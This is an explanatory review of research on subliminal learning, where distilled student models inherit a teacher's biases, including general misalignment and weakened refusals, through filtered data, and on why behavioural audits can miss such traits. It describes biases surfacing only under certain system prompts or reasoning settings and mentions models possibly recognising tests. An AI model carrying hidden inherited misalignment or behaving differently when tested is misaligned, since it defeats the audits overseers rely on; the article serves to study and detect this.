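# Whether a distilled model can inherit biases that behavioural audits miss

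## How distillation can pass on a bias that the training data never mentions

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to transfer abilities from a capable model to a new one, and they commonly filter the teacher's outputs first so that the student copies only what they want. Filtering does not always work, because a student can pick up a bias (a systematic lean towards some answer or manner) from its teacher by training on text that has no visible connection with that bias. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*.

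Subliminal learning makes it harder to vouch for a distilled model. The usual check is a behavioural audit, in which the auditor gives the model test prompts and examines its answers. In some experiments published in 2026, the students' answers hardly changed, but researchers could measure the teacher's bias inside the students and use it to steer their output. How much a behavioural audit can establish about such a student depends first on how the bias gets into it.

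### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or, in some models, a whole three-digit number. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The vocabulary often has 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A temperature setting controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one; at temperature zero it never does.

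A language model computes its logits from the text through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its input by large matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. The weights are the same for every prompt, but the intermediate results, called activations, change with the prompt.

At each step of training, an optimiser works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training text, and adjusts the weights to lower it. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller collection with a particular purpose. In distillation, the base model is the model from which the student's training starts.

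Fine-tuning may update every weight (full fine-tuning) or leave the weights alone and learn a small addition to them. The commonest addition is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and d′ columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here r is the rank, B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d′ columns, and α is a constant that sets the size of the addition. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, whereas at rank 8, A and B together have 65,536. LoRA therefore trains far fewer parameters, and it confines the change in the weights to a few directions.

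Distillation has two forms, soft and hard. Let T(v) and S(v) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v at some position in a text. In soft distillation, the student trains on all of the teacher's probabilities. The loss at each position is commonly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of T(v) log(T(v)/S(v)), which is zero only when T(v) = S(v) for every token. In hard distillation, the student trains only on one token v sampled from the teacher's probabilities, and the loss is −log S(v).

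Soft distillation has an obvious way to pass on a bias, through the probabilities the teacher gives to words that never appear in the text. A teacher that favours bears may give the token "bear" slightly more probability in the middle of a text about something else, and the student learns to match it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by training students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they also removed animal names from the loss, the transfer of a preference for bears dropped sharply, though some of it survived. This mechanism cannot explain the founding experiment, which used hard distillation, because a list of numbers contains no probability for "bear".

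### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues worked mainly with models from OpenAI, among them the small GPT-4.1 nano. Their procedure had five steps.

1. They took a base model and gave it a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's messages, to the effect that it loves owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and collected replies of the form "285, 574, 384".
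3. They threw out every reply that contained anything but numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the system prompt. This was the student.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that a student trained on numbers from the model with the owl prompt named the owl more than 60% of the time. A control student, which went through the same training on numbers from the model without the prompt, named it 12% of the time. The paper appeared in *Nature* on April 15, 2026.

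The result held for several other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems instead of numbers. It also held when the experimenters gave the teacher its preference by fine-tuning, without a system prompt. But Cloud and colleagues failed to transmit a tendency to seek wealth, and they did not expect something as exact as a long password to transfer. They searched the filtered data for traces of the transmitted traits, by hand and with other language models, and found none.

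Traits more worrying than a taste for owls can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In one version of the experiment, the teacher was a misaligned model, meaning one whose behaviour runs against its developers' intentions and human interests. The experimenters removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. In another version, they kept only worked solutions that reached the right answer and contained nothing objectionable. Students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, while the controls did not. The headline of Hughes's article quotes one reply, which recommends murdering a man in his sleep. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) point out in *Subliminal Steering* that the misalignment passed on is a general worsening of behaviour with no particular aim, and that the effects so far are modest.

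The owl student may have acquired a preference for owls, or only a tendency to output the word "owl". The difference matters for audits because the two biases would show up under different prompts. A reader who repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1 nano reported, in the comments under the announcement by Cloud and colleagues, that the student also named "owl" as its *least* favourite animal about 1% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Tang and colleagues have better data on this, from small models. On prompts about favourite animals, the student's probability for the teacher's animal rose by 0.29 to 0.47. On prompts where an animal would make no sense, it rose by 0.018. The combined probability of nine other animals fell slightly. This looks more like a preference, with a small general tendency to output the word.

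### Why the base model matters

When the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano and the student was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the owl numbers had no effect. The numbers evidently carry a pattern specific to the model that generated them. Cloud and colleagues support this with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from identical weights. If the teacher takes one small training step towards its trait, and the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs, the student's step cannot move it further from the trait, as measured by the loss used to train the trait into the teacher.

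Suppose the student is trained with a squared-error loss. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be the matrix that maps a small change in weights to the resulting change in outputs on the chosen inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ, and a gradient step to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The inner product of the two weight changes is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Since Δ was a gradient descent step on the teacher's loss, the student's step cannot, to first order, increase that loss. This argument applies only when both models start from the same weights, and so have the same J.

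The theorem is narrower than the experiment because it covers only single steps of soft distillation without a filter. It rules out movement away from the trait but does not guarantee any particular amount of movement towards it. One of the researchers acknowledged in the discussion of the announcement that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict their results.

Later work shows that bias can pass between models that don't share a base model, though with number data the transfer is much weaker. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan transferred between model families through normal-looking text, which can carry more meaning than numbers. Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models even with numbers. They used Pythia-160M, an openly available model with 160 million weights,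 and variants with different starting weights or a different order of training data. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students did so, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% did so, still far more than chance would produce, but the median gain was 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general command of language.

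### Measuring the transfer

The measure behind these comparisons is simple. Let p(student) be the probability that the student gives the trait answer, averaged over a set of test prompts, and p(control) the same for a control student. Then

transfer = p(student) − p(control)

For the owl experiment, the transfer is more than 48 percentage points. Comparing the student with the untouched base model would be easier but can mislead, because training on thousands of lists of numbers shifts a model's answers by itself. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights named the cat as its favourite animal 9.5% of the time before fine-tuning, but only 1.4% of the time after training at rank 128 on numbers from a teacher biased toward cats. A control student is needed to measure how much of such a change comes from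 the teacher's bias.

Researchers estimate the probabilities either by sampling many answers and counting those that contain the target word, or by reading the target token's probability directly. Counting is close to what an ordinary audit does, but it can miss relevant answers. Nief and colleagues found that students of a wolf-loving teacher often chose the wolverine, which the count misses because the word does not contain the string "wolf". The two methods can also disagree. In *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*, Feng (2026) tracked one student through training. The probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but its share of sampled answers stayed near zero for a thousand steps and then rose sharply. Feng's likely explanation is that the sampling rule discarded all but the most likely tokens, so "cat" was not sampled while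 its probability was still small.

### Divergence tokens

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, ICLR 2026) locates the signal in a small part of the data. The owl teacher generates lists of numbers while its system prompt expresses a love of owls. At most positions in a list, the same model would have predicted the same next token if its prompt had expressed a love of cats or some other animal. At a few positions the prediction differs. For example, the owl teacher might continue with a 3 where the cat teacher would have continued with an 8. Schrodi and colleagues call these places divergence tokens, and found that they make up about 5% to 18% of the tokens.

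They then trained students on the same data but counted only some tokens in the loss. Students trained on the divergence tokens alone still acquired the bias, while those trained on all the other tokens acquired little or none of it. The other teachers were used only to identify the divergence tokens, not to generate training data. Where every teacher would have written the same digit, the digit cannot distinguish an owl teacher from a cat teacher, so learning to predict it doesn't push the student towards either bias. A divergence token is evidence for one bias over the others, and over thousands of examples only the teacher's actual bias is consistent with all of them.

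This account replaced some simpler ones. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* had proposed that certain number tokens are entangled with certain animals, so that raising the probability of one raises the other. In support, the lab showed that a Qwen model became more likely to name an animal when its system prompt said it loved the associated number. The effect appeared for 12 of 18 animals. But Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer requires neither this entanglement nor repeated random sampling, through which a teacher's probabilities might gradually leak into its text. How often the teacher uses each number may still matter in some models. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training data with independent random draws that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

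A model can acquire a bias in this way even without a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers but left out of the loss those whose omission they calculated would favour a given animal. The models' favourite animals changed accordingly, and the bias came entirely from the choice of which numbers to leave out.

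The same sensitivity makes the effect easy to disrupt. Schrodi and colleagues report that masking the divergence tokens removes most of the transfer. Even rewording the prompts in the training data, or mixing in numbers from a different model with the same bias, usually does so too.

### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments on open models used LoRA, often at rank 8. To test whether the effect depends on LoRA, Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students at many ranks, with 10,000 examples each, and found that the transfer first rises with rank and then falls. The untrained model named the owl 1.3% of the time, while the students named it 0.8% of the time at rank 2, 10.9% at rank 8, 21.4% at rank 64 and 2.1% at rank 256. The transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning. They conclude in their paper's title that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is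 Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single direction that the student learns in its activations, and also reports no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models.

Morgulis and Hewitt found that LoRA is not required in general. Instead of giving the teacher a system prompt, they found a vector that makes the model produce a target phrase when added to its activations, and added it while the teacher wrote its numbers. This gives a stronger signal than a system prompt. It transferred biases in four models, three of which had shown no meaningful transfer from a system prompt. It also worked under full fine-tuning, with a similar number of examples. This does not refute Nief and colleagues' finding for their own setup, because the two studies used different kinds of teacher.

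Feng used the same model and the same kind of teacher as Nief and colleagues. At their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, Feng found the same rise and fall in transfer across ranks. With a separate learning rate for each rank, the low ranks also transferred the bias, but rank 256 and full fine-tuning stayed at the baseline until they had more data. With 250,000 examples, every rank transferred the bias, and full fine-tuning caught up as the number approached a million. Forty passes over the same 10,000 examples transferred less of the bias than two passes over 25,800 different ones. This fits the divergence-token explanation, since repetition adds no new divergence tokens.

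The choice of optimiser also affects transfer. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights. When Tang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Pythia-160M, they found no transfer with AdamW at any of eight learning rates. They found weak transfer with SGD, but the student also lost some of its general language ability.

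| Study | Source of the teacher's bias | Examples | Transfer under full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | system prompt | 10,000 | none |
| Blank and colleagues | system prompt | 10,000 | none, in three models |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | vector added to activations | 10,000 | yes |
| Feng | system prompt | 10,000 to 1 million | none at 10,000; strong near 1 million |
| Tang and colleagues | fine-tuning | 10,000 | none with AdamW, weak with SGD |

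In the results reported so far, full fine-tuning does not transfer the bias with 10,000 examples, an ordinary teacher and an Adam-type optimiser, but it does with a stronger teacher or much more data. "Artefact" is therefore too strong a word, and the null results at 10,000 examples offer little reassurance to a developer who distils on a large scale. The original experiment does not settle the matter, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models.

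Nief and colleagues also found that whether a student shows an inherited preference can depend on the system prompt used in testing, which matters for audits. Qwen models come with a default system prompt that gives the model's name and maker. Owl students trained at rank 64 and tested with this prompt named the owl 21.4% of the time. The same students did so 1.0% of the time under an empty system prompt and 1.6% under one that named ChatGPT. Wolf students trained at rank 8 under the ChatGPT prompt answered "wolf" 97.9% of the time when tested under it, but 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The preference seems to depend on particular tokens. When the researchers applied the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect returned, but very little did when they applied it everywhere else. Cloud and colleagues had seen something similar with their Qwen students,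 which showed the animal preference more reliably when a few numbers came before the question.

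## What a behavioural audit can and cannot rule out

A behavioural audit has three parts: a sample of prompts, a way of scoring the replies, and a comparison model meant to lack the bias. The audit can miss a bias in the student because the prompts don't bring it out, the scoring overlooks it, or the comparison model shares it. Even when all three parts are sound, a bias can be too small to detect with the number of prompts used, and the auditor can easily calculate how large a bias could go undetected.

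### Zero hits in a thousand prompts

Suppose an auditor worries that a student model will sometimes recommend violence. No such reply is acceptable, so the auditor can count bad replies without a comparison model. The auditor tests the student on n prompts drawn independently from some collection and finds no bad replies. If the student's true rate of bad replies is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

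With 1,000 prompts and no bad replies, the bound is 0.3%. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. A service that answers a million such prompts a day could produce up to 3,000 bad replies a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million prompts with no bad replies.

The bound also assumes that the scorer catches every bad reply. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a language model to detect harmful medical advice. In an initial test on answers already known to be harmful, the model labelled 77% of them harmful. With such a scorer, 1,000 prompts with no flagged replies bound the rate of bad replies at about 0.39%. The assumption that the prompts are independent matters more. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 questions in ten wordings each, and the student responds the same way to all ten wordings, the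 audit has only 100 independent tests and the bound rises to 3%.

The most serious limit is that the bound holds only for the collection the prompts came from. If a bias appears only under a condition that one prompt in 10,000 meets, a sample of 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of including at least one such prompt. A larger sample does not help if no prompt in the collection meets the condition. For example, a billion English prompts that show no bias put no bound on a bias that appears only in Finnish. A student can inherit such conditional behaviour from its teacher, including sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) that depends on a cue in the prompt.

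### How many questions a small shift needs

Most biases are leans towards an answer that an unbiased model also gives sometimes, so the auditor has to compare two rates. The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each model answers its own random set of questions, the number needed per model is

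n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and δ is the difference between them. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

On a multiple-choice test with four options, an unbiased model picks option C 25% of the time. If the student picks it 35% of the time, the formula gives about 330 questions per model. If the student picks it 25.2% of the time, the formula gives about 740,000, because it divides by the square of the difference. The second case matters because some students with a measurable internal bias barely change their choice of answer letter.

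The auditor can use far fewer questions by giving both models the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics. Almost any model will answer C to some questions and almost never to others, and this variation adds noise to the comparison when the two models answer different questions. When they answer the same ones, the auditor can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, which cancels the variation they share. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, the number of questions needed is multiplied by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.9 would cut 740,000 questions to 74,000.

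Pairing cannot remove the randomness of sampling, because each model picks its tokens independently. Miller recommends reading the probability of the answer token where possible, and otherwise sampling several answers to each question. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Combining the two measures can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If the student's probability of C exceeds the control student's by 0.2 points on average, and this gap has a standard deviation of two points across questions, about 800 questions are enough. The figure of 740,000 therefore reflects an inefficient design, and an audit could in principle detect a shift that small. It is harder to show that the shift comes from the teacher, because any two students differ a little by chance. Nief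 and colleagues found that transfer varied mostly with the random seed used to generate the teacher's data, and much less with the seed used in training. An auditor who wants to attribute a small shift to the teacher therefore needs several students and several controls.

Published audits often fall well short of these numbers. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model. One well-known misalignment test has only eight questions, so thousands of replies to it are not all independent. In Kaplan's own experiments, which put each question in six wordings, the correlation among wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

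An auditor should not report "no significant difference" as though it meant "no difference". Kaplan gives each null result as a range, the smallest interval around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval of the difference, so that a reader can judge whether a bias within that range would matter. With 30 questions per trait, the tests could reliably detect shifts of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the good answer, and of 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more.

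### What to compare the student with

A student can inherit a bias and still match the base model, because training on numbers can by itself make a model name some animals less often. If this training cuts the rate of "cat" answers from 9% to 2%, and the teacher's bias raises it back to 9%, a comparison with the base model shows no difference. Comparing the student with a control trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher would reveal the seven-point effect of the bias.

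The same problem arises with refusals. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered Llama 3.1's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. An auditor comparing a model fine-tuned on harmful answers with the original would have blamed those answers for a drop that any fine-tuning might cause.

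Comparing a student with a control works only if the control's teacher is known to lack the bias. In a laboratory, the experimenter ensures this by leaving out the system prompt about owls. A developer who distils from a commercial model has no such version to use. If the control's teacher is an earlier release with the same bias, both students inherit it and there is no difference between them.

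### Traits the auditor did not think of

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that the danger comes from unknown traits, since anyone who knew which trait to suspect could test for it directly. They call the channel undetectable by behavioural audits, but their argument supports only the weaker claim that an audit misses traits its questions do not cover.

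An auditor can make a well-informed guess about which bias to test for and still miss the largest change. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 preferences, such as a favourite colour, and measured how much its student's probability rose for all 30. They repeated this in 30 settings with different models, kinds of trait and kinds of training data, for a total of 900 students. In 678 of them (75.3%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508, a trait from the same group of related traits gained more than the teacher's. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald" in its student, so an auditor who asked only about emerald would have underestimated the change. These gains are ratios of probabilities, so a rare answer can multiply many times and stay rare, but the pattern persisted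 when Zhao and Zhong ranked the answers by their final probability.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) ranked 30 possible answers by how much the student's log-probability for each exceeded the base model's. The true trait was in the top three for 18 students but first for only 5. For example, students of an eagle-loving teacher gained more on "hawk" than on "eagle". Such a ranking can point an auditor to traits close to the true one, and follow-up questions can then narrow them down.

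An overall score can hide a change in one behaviour by averaging it with others. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of behaviour after harmful fine-tuning. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the model's score for turning down extra resources and influence fell by about 18 points.

Researchers face a related temptation, to report the traits that transferred and drop those that did not. A confusion matrix guards against this. The researcher fixes a list of N traits in advance and gives each one to a teacher. A trait stays on the list only if the test questions detect it in a model that certainly has it. The researcher then trains a student from each teacher and tests every student for every trait, which fills a table of N rows and N columns. Let yᵢⱼ be the rise in trait j, relative to the untrained model, in the student of teacher i. The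 researcher fits

yᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + cⱼ + γdᵢⱼ + noise

μ is the average rise over the whole table, rᵢ is the extra rise of student i on every trait, and cⱼ is the extra rise of trait j in every student. The term dᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so γ measures how much more the teacher's own trait rises than the rest of the table would predict. If every model trained on numbers grows fonder of dragons, cⱼ for dragons includes that increase and γ does not change. The number of tests grows with N², but the researcher can skip some off-diagonal cells and still fit the formula.

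This method shows whether a training procedure passes on traits. It is less useful for judging one finished student, because the auditor has a single row of the table and does not know which column is the teacher's. It also covers only the traits on the list. A long list is still much better than one suspected trait, but thirty tests at the 5% level give one or two false alarms on average, and a threshold strict enough to prevent them roughly doubles the number of questions each test needs. Including several students and controls multiplies the comparisons again. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to that case.

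### The same student under other prompts

A student can show its bias under one system prompt but not another, as the owl and wolf students of Nief and colleagues did. Egan and colleagues cite this as a known weakness of subliminal traits. Eagle and cat students showed the same pattern. Eagle students trained at rank 128 under Qwen's default prompt named the eagle 71.9% of the time under that prompt, 7.9% under an empty one and 11.7% under one that named ChatGPT. For cat students trained at rank 8, the figures were 39.0%, 2.6% and 1.0%.

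In one set of results, even testing under the training prompt would have missed the bias. With the default prompt in its usual place, owl students trained at rank 2 named the owl 0.8% of the time, below the untrained model's 1.3%. When the experimenters moved the same text to the start of the user's message, the students named the owl 37.0% of the time. The new position alone does not explain the increase, because students trained at rank 512 named the owl only 3.1% of the time with the text there.

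A bias that appears only under one prompt is less dangerous to users who never encounter that prompt. But a student model is often deployed with the same prompt it was trained under, and an auditor who tests it through a different interface, without that prompt, may miss the bias.

For models that can reason in writing before they answer, the reasoning setting matters just as much. Kaplan's main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason first or answer directly. One version, trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful, answered 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would accept resources or influence beyond what its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave the good answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. On medical questions it had not trained on, it gave harmful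 advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without. Even with only 256 tokens of reasoning, about a paragraph, most of the change did not show.

The harmful advice was visible in the training data, so this was not subliminal learning. But the case shows that a model can pass a careful test with a narrow margin of error and still fail badly under a setting that operators change to save money. The remedy is simple, because the auditor only has to run the test twice, once under each setting.

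### Scoring the replies

An auditor can score a student's replies in at least four ways, which do not always give the same result. The simplest is to take the greedy answer, the one the model gives at temperature zero. This makes the test repeatable but hides any bias that does not change the top answer. Suppose the control student gives "panda" a probability of 50% and "owl" 1%, while the audited student gives them 45% and 30%. Both answer "panda" every time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it also distorts the measurement. If a model's chance of a right answer varies evenly across questions from one third to certainty, its average score is 67% at the ordinary temperature. The same model scores 75% at temperature zero.

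Sampling many answers at the temperature used in deployment comes closer to what users see, but the result also depends on the question. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, warn that direct one-word questions can miss most of the transfer. Many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when given everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story. Feng and colleagues recommend asking both kinds of question and counting mentions of the trait in the everyday answers.

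Reading token probabilities avoids sampling noise and can detect a bias before it appears in sampled answers. Feng and colleagues gave their student models the beginning of an answer, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measured the probability that the teacher's favorite animal came next, averaged over eight such openings. This method needs a provider that reveals token probabilities, and it works poorly for a model that reasons first, because the answer depends on hundreds of tokens it has not yet written.

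Open-ended traits such as helpfulness or deceit have no target word to count, so auditors usually have another language model judge each reply. Kaplan's measurements suggest that this adds little noise. Scoring the same 600 replies twice gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness, so asking more questions helps more than using a better judge. A judge's systematic errors also tend to cancel when it scores both the student and the control, but not if the judge does not detect the student's bias or has the same bias.

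### An audit of inherited harmfulness

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a teacher's damaged safety training passes to its student. Their teachers were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each, they found the direction in activation space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and subtracted a multiple of it from the model's activations as it ran, which made the teacher less likely to refuse. They then had each steered teacher answer 1,000 harmless prompts and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. They trained a control student on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

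Each model then replied to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply was safe. The transfer ratio is the student's increase in unsafe replies compared with the control student, divided by the teacher's increase compared with the same model without steering. A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's increase passed to the student, and 1 means all of it did.

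| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The simple behavioural test was enough to detect large effects. At the strongest setting, the Qwen student's result was 60% (95% confidence interval 49.7% to 69.4%), far above the control's interval of 2.8% to 12.5%.

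The smaller effects are less clear. Konig and colleagues conclude that Llama has a sharp threshold, below which almost nothing transfers, while transfer in Qwen rises continuously. But 5 unsafe replies in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, so the Llama student at −0.15 could have inherited a fifth of its teacher's damage and still given this result. Qwen's rise from 6% to 12% at −0.10 could also be sampling noise, and detecting it reliably with separate samples would take about 350 prompts per model. An auditor with 100 prompts might reasonably have passed both students.

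Konig and colleagues removed repetitive or broken answers but did not report searching the rest for visible signs of a more compliant teacher, so the transfer may not be wholly subliminal. They also did not steer a teacher along a random direction, which would test whether disturbing the teacher in any way weakens its student's refusals.

### The case for behavioural tests

Despite these gaps, behavioural tests measure what matters to users. Bad medical advice harms users, but a bias in the activations that never affects any reply does not. Internal measurements can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. When Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on correct medical advice, the shift in an internal measure of power-seeking was about twice the further shift that harmful advice then caused. After the correct advice, the model's answers to questions about resources and influence did not get worse. An audit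 based only on internal evidence might have failed this harmless student.

Behavioural tests also need no access to the weights, so an outside auditor can run them on any model that accepts prompts. Their error rates are easier to check than those of most internal methods. Kaplan compared two independent samples from the same model, where the true difference must be zero, and repeated this for 40 versions of the models. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 cases, the expected number.

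A larger sample does not help if a model recognises a test and behaves differently. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the others, which suggests that recognition did not distort these results. This finding is weak evidence about models that conceal a bias on purpose, which Kaplan did not study.

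A behavioural audit can put an upper limit on how often a student gives a particular kind of bad reply, but no finite set of prompts can show that the student has no inherited bias at all. If an auditor puts 1,000 independent prompts to the student and finds no replies of that kind, they can state with 95% confidence that it gives them less than 0.3% of the time. The auditor also has to specify the source of the prompts, the system prompt, the reasoning and sampling settings, how often the scorer misses bad replies, and the numerical precision of the weights, since each of these can change the result.

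## What probing, steering and ablation show about a student

An auditor who has a student's weights can look for an inherited bias in its activations as well as in its answers. Most internal audits use the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model used in many of these experiments, the list has 3,584 entries, so a token's activations at a given layer are a point in a 3,584-dimensional space, and a trait direction is a vector in that space. An auditor can use four methods, which support different conclusions: reading a score along such a vector (probing), finding the vector along which training moved the student (difference of means), adding a vector to the activations (steering), and removing one (ablation).

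### What each method can establish

In the simplest kind of probing, the auditor takes a trait direction v̂ of length 1 and computes v̂·h, which measures how far the activations h lie along it. A high score shows that information about the trait is present at that layer, but not that later layers use it. The information may also be cruder than the auditor assumes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* compares students of teachers whose system prompts expressed love for the colour crimson, hatred of it, or a habit of thinking about it. Students of the crimson-loving teacher named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, and students of the crimson-hating teacher in 3%. But probes on unrelated photographs showed about the same shift towards crimson in all three groups, so they detected the topic but not the attitude.

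To compute a difference of means, the auditor runs the student and the base model on the same prompts, averages each model's activations and subtracts the base model's average from the student's. The result is the average shift that training caused. Any fine-tuning causes some shift, so a shift alone is not evidence of a trait. Researchers instead compare its direction with the teacher's using cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

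Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength. If this makes the base model start naming owls, v is enough to produce the trait at that strength. The student may still name owls through a different mechanism.

Ablation replaces h with h − (v̂·h)v̂, which removes the component along v̂ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the student then names owls less often, its answers depended on that component. Ablation is the most direct test of what the student relies on, but an auditor cannot use it in this way on a bias that never appears in the answers, because there is no behaviour to reduce.

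### A student whose activations and answers agree

Blank and colleagues applied all of these methods except a trained probe to students of prompted teachers, mostly in Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. Let x be a request to continue a list of numbers, and let h be the activations at the marker that opens the model's reply. The teacher vector t and the student vector s are

t = mean over x of [h(base, trait prompt + x) − h(base, neutral prompt + x)]

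s = mean over x of [h(student, neutral prompt + x) − h(base, neutral prompt + x)]

The vector t measures how the trait prompt changes the activations. Both terms of s use the neutral prompt, so s measures only the effect of training.

Blank and colleagues computed the cosine between t and the student's shift at intervals over the first 1,000 training steps. The cosine rose steadily to a high value for every trait but stayed at about 0.1 for a control student.

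The control value of 0.1 is higher than chance would give, since two random vectors in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Training on any model-written numbers seems to move the activations slightly towards every teacher's vector. The teacher vectors also resemble each other, because the prompts behind them differ in only a word or two. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, the vectors of six teachers had cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 with one another. A student of the owl teacher would therefore have nearly as high a cosine with the cat teacher's vector as with the owl teacher's.

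The remedy is to subtract the average vector across traits from each vector, which leaves the part specific to one trait. When Blank and colleagues did this, matching teachers and students still had high cosines, while mismatched pairs were mostly near zero. The effect was smaller in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, which used a newer Qwen model that also processes images. Over 30 students, centring reduced the cosine between student and teacher vectors from 0.63 to 0.31, compared with −0.15 for the two other teachers in the same category. The negative value is weak evidence because the three centred vectors sum to zero, so a positive cosine with one pushes the others down. It is stronger evidence that all 30 students were closest to their own teacher, since guessing would match only a third of them.

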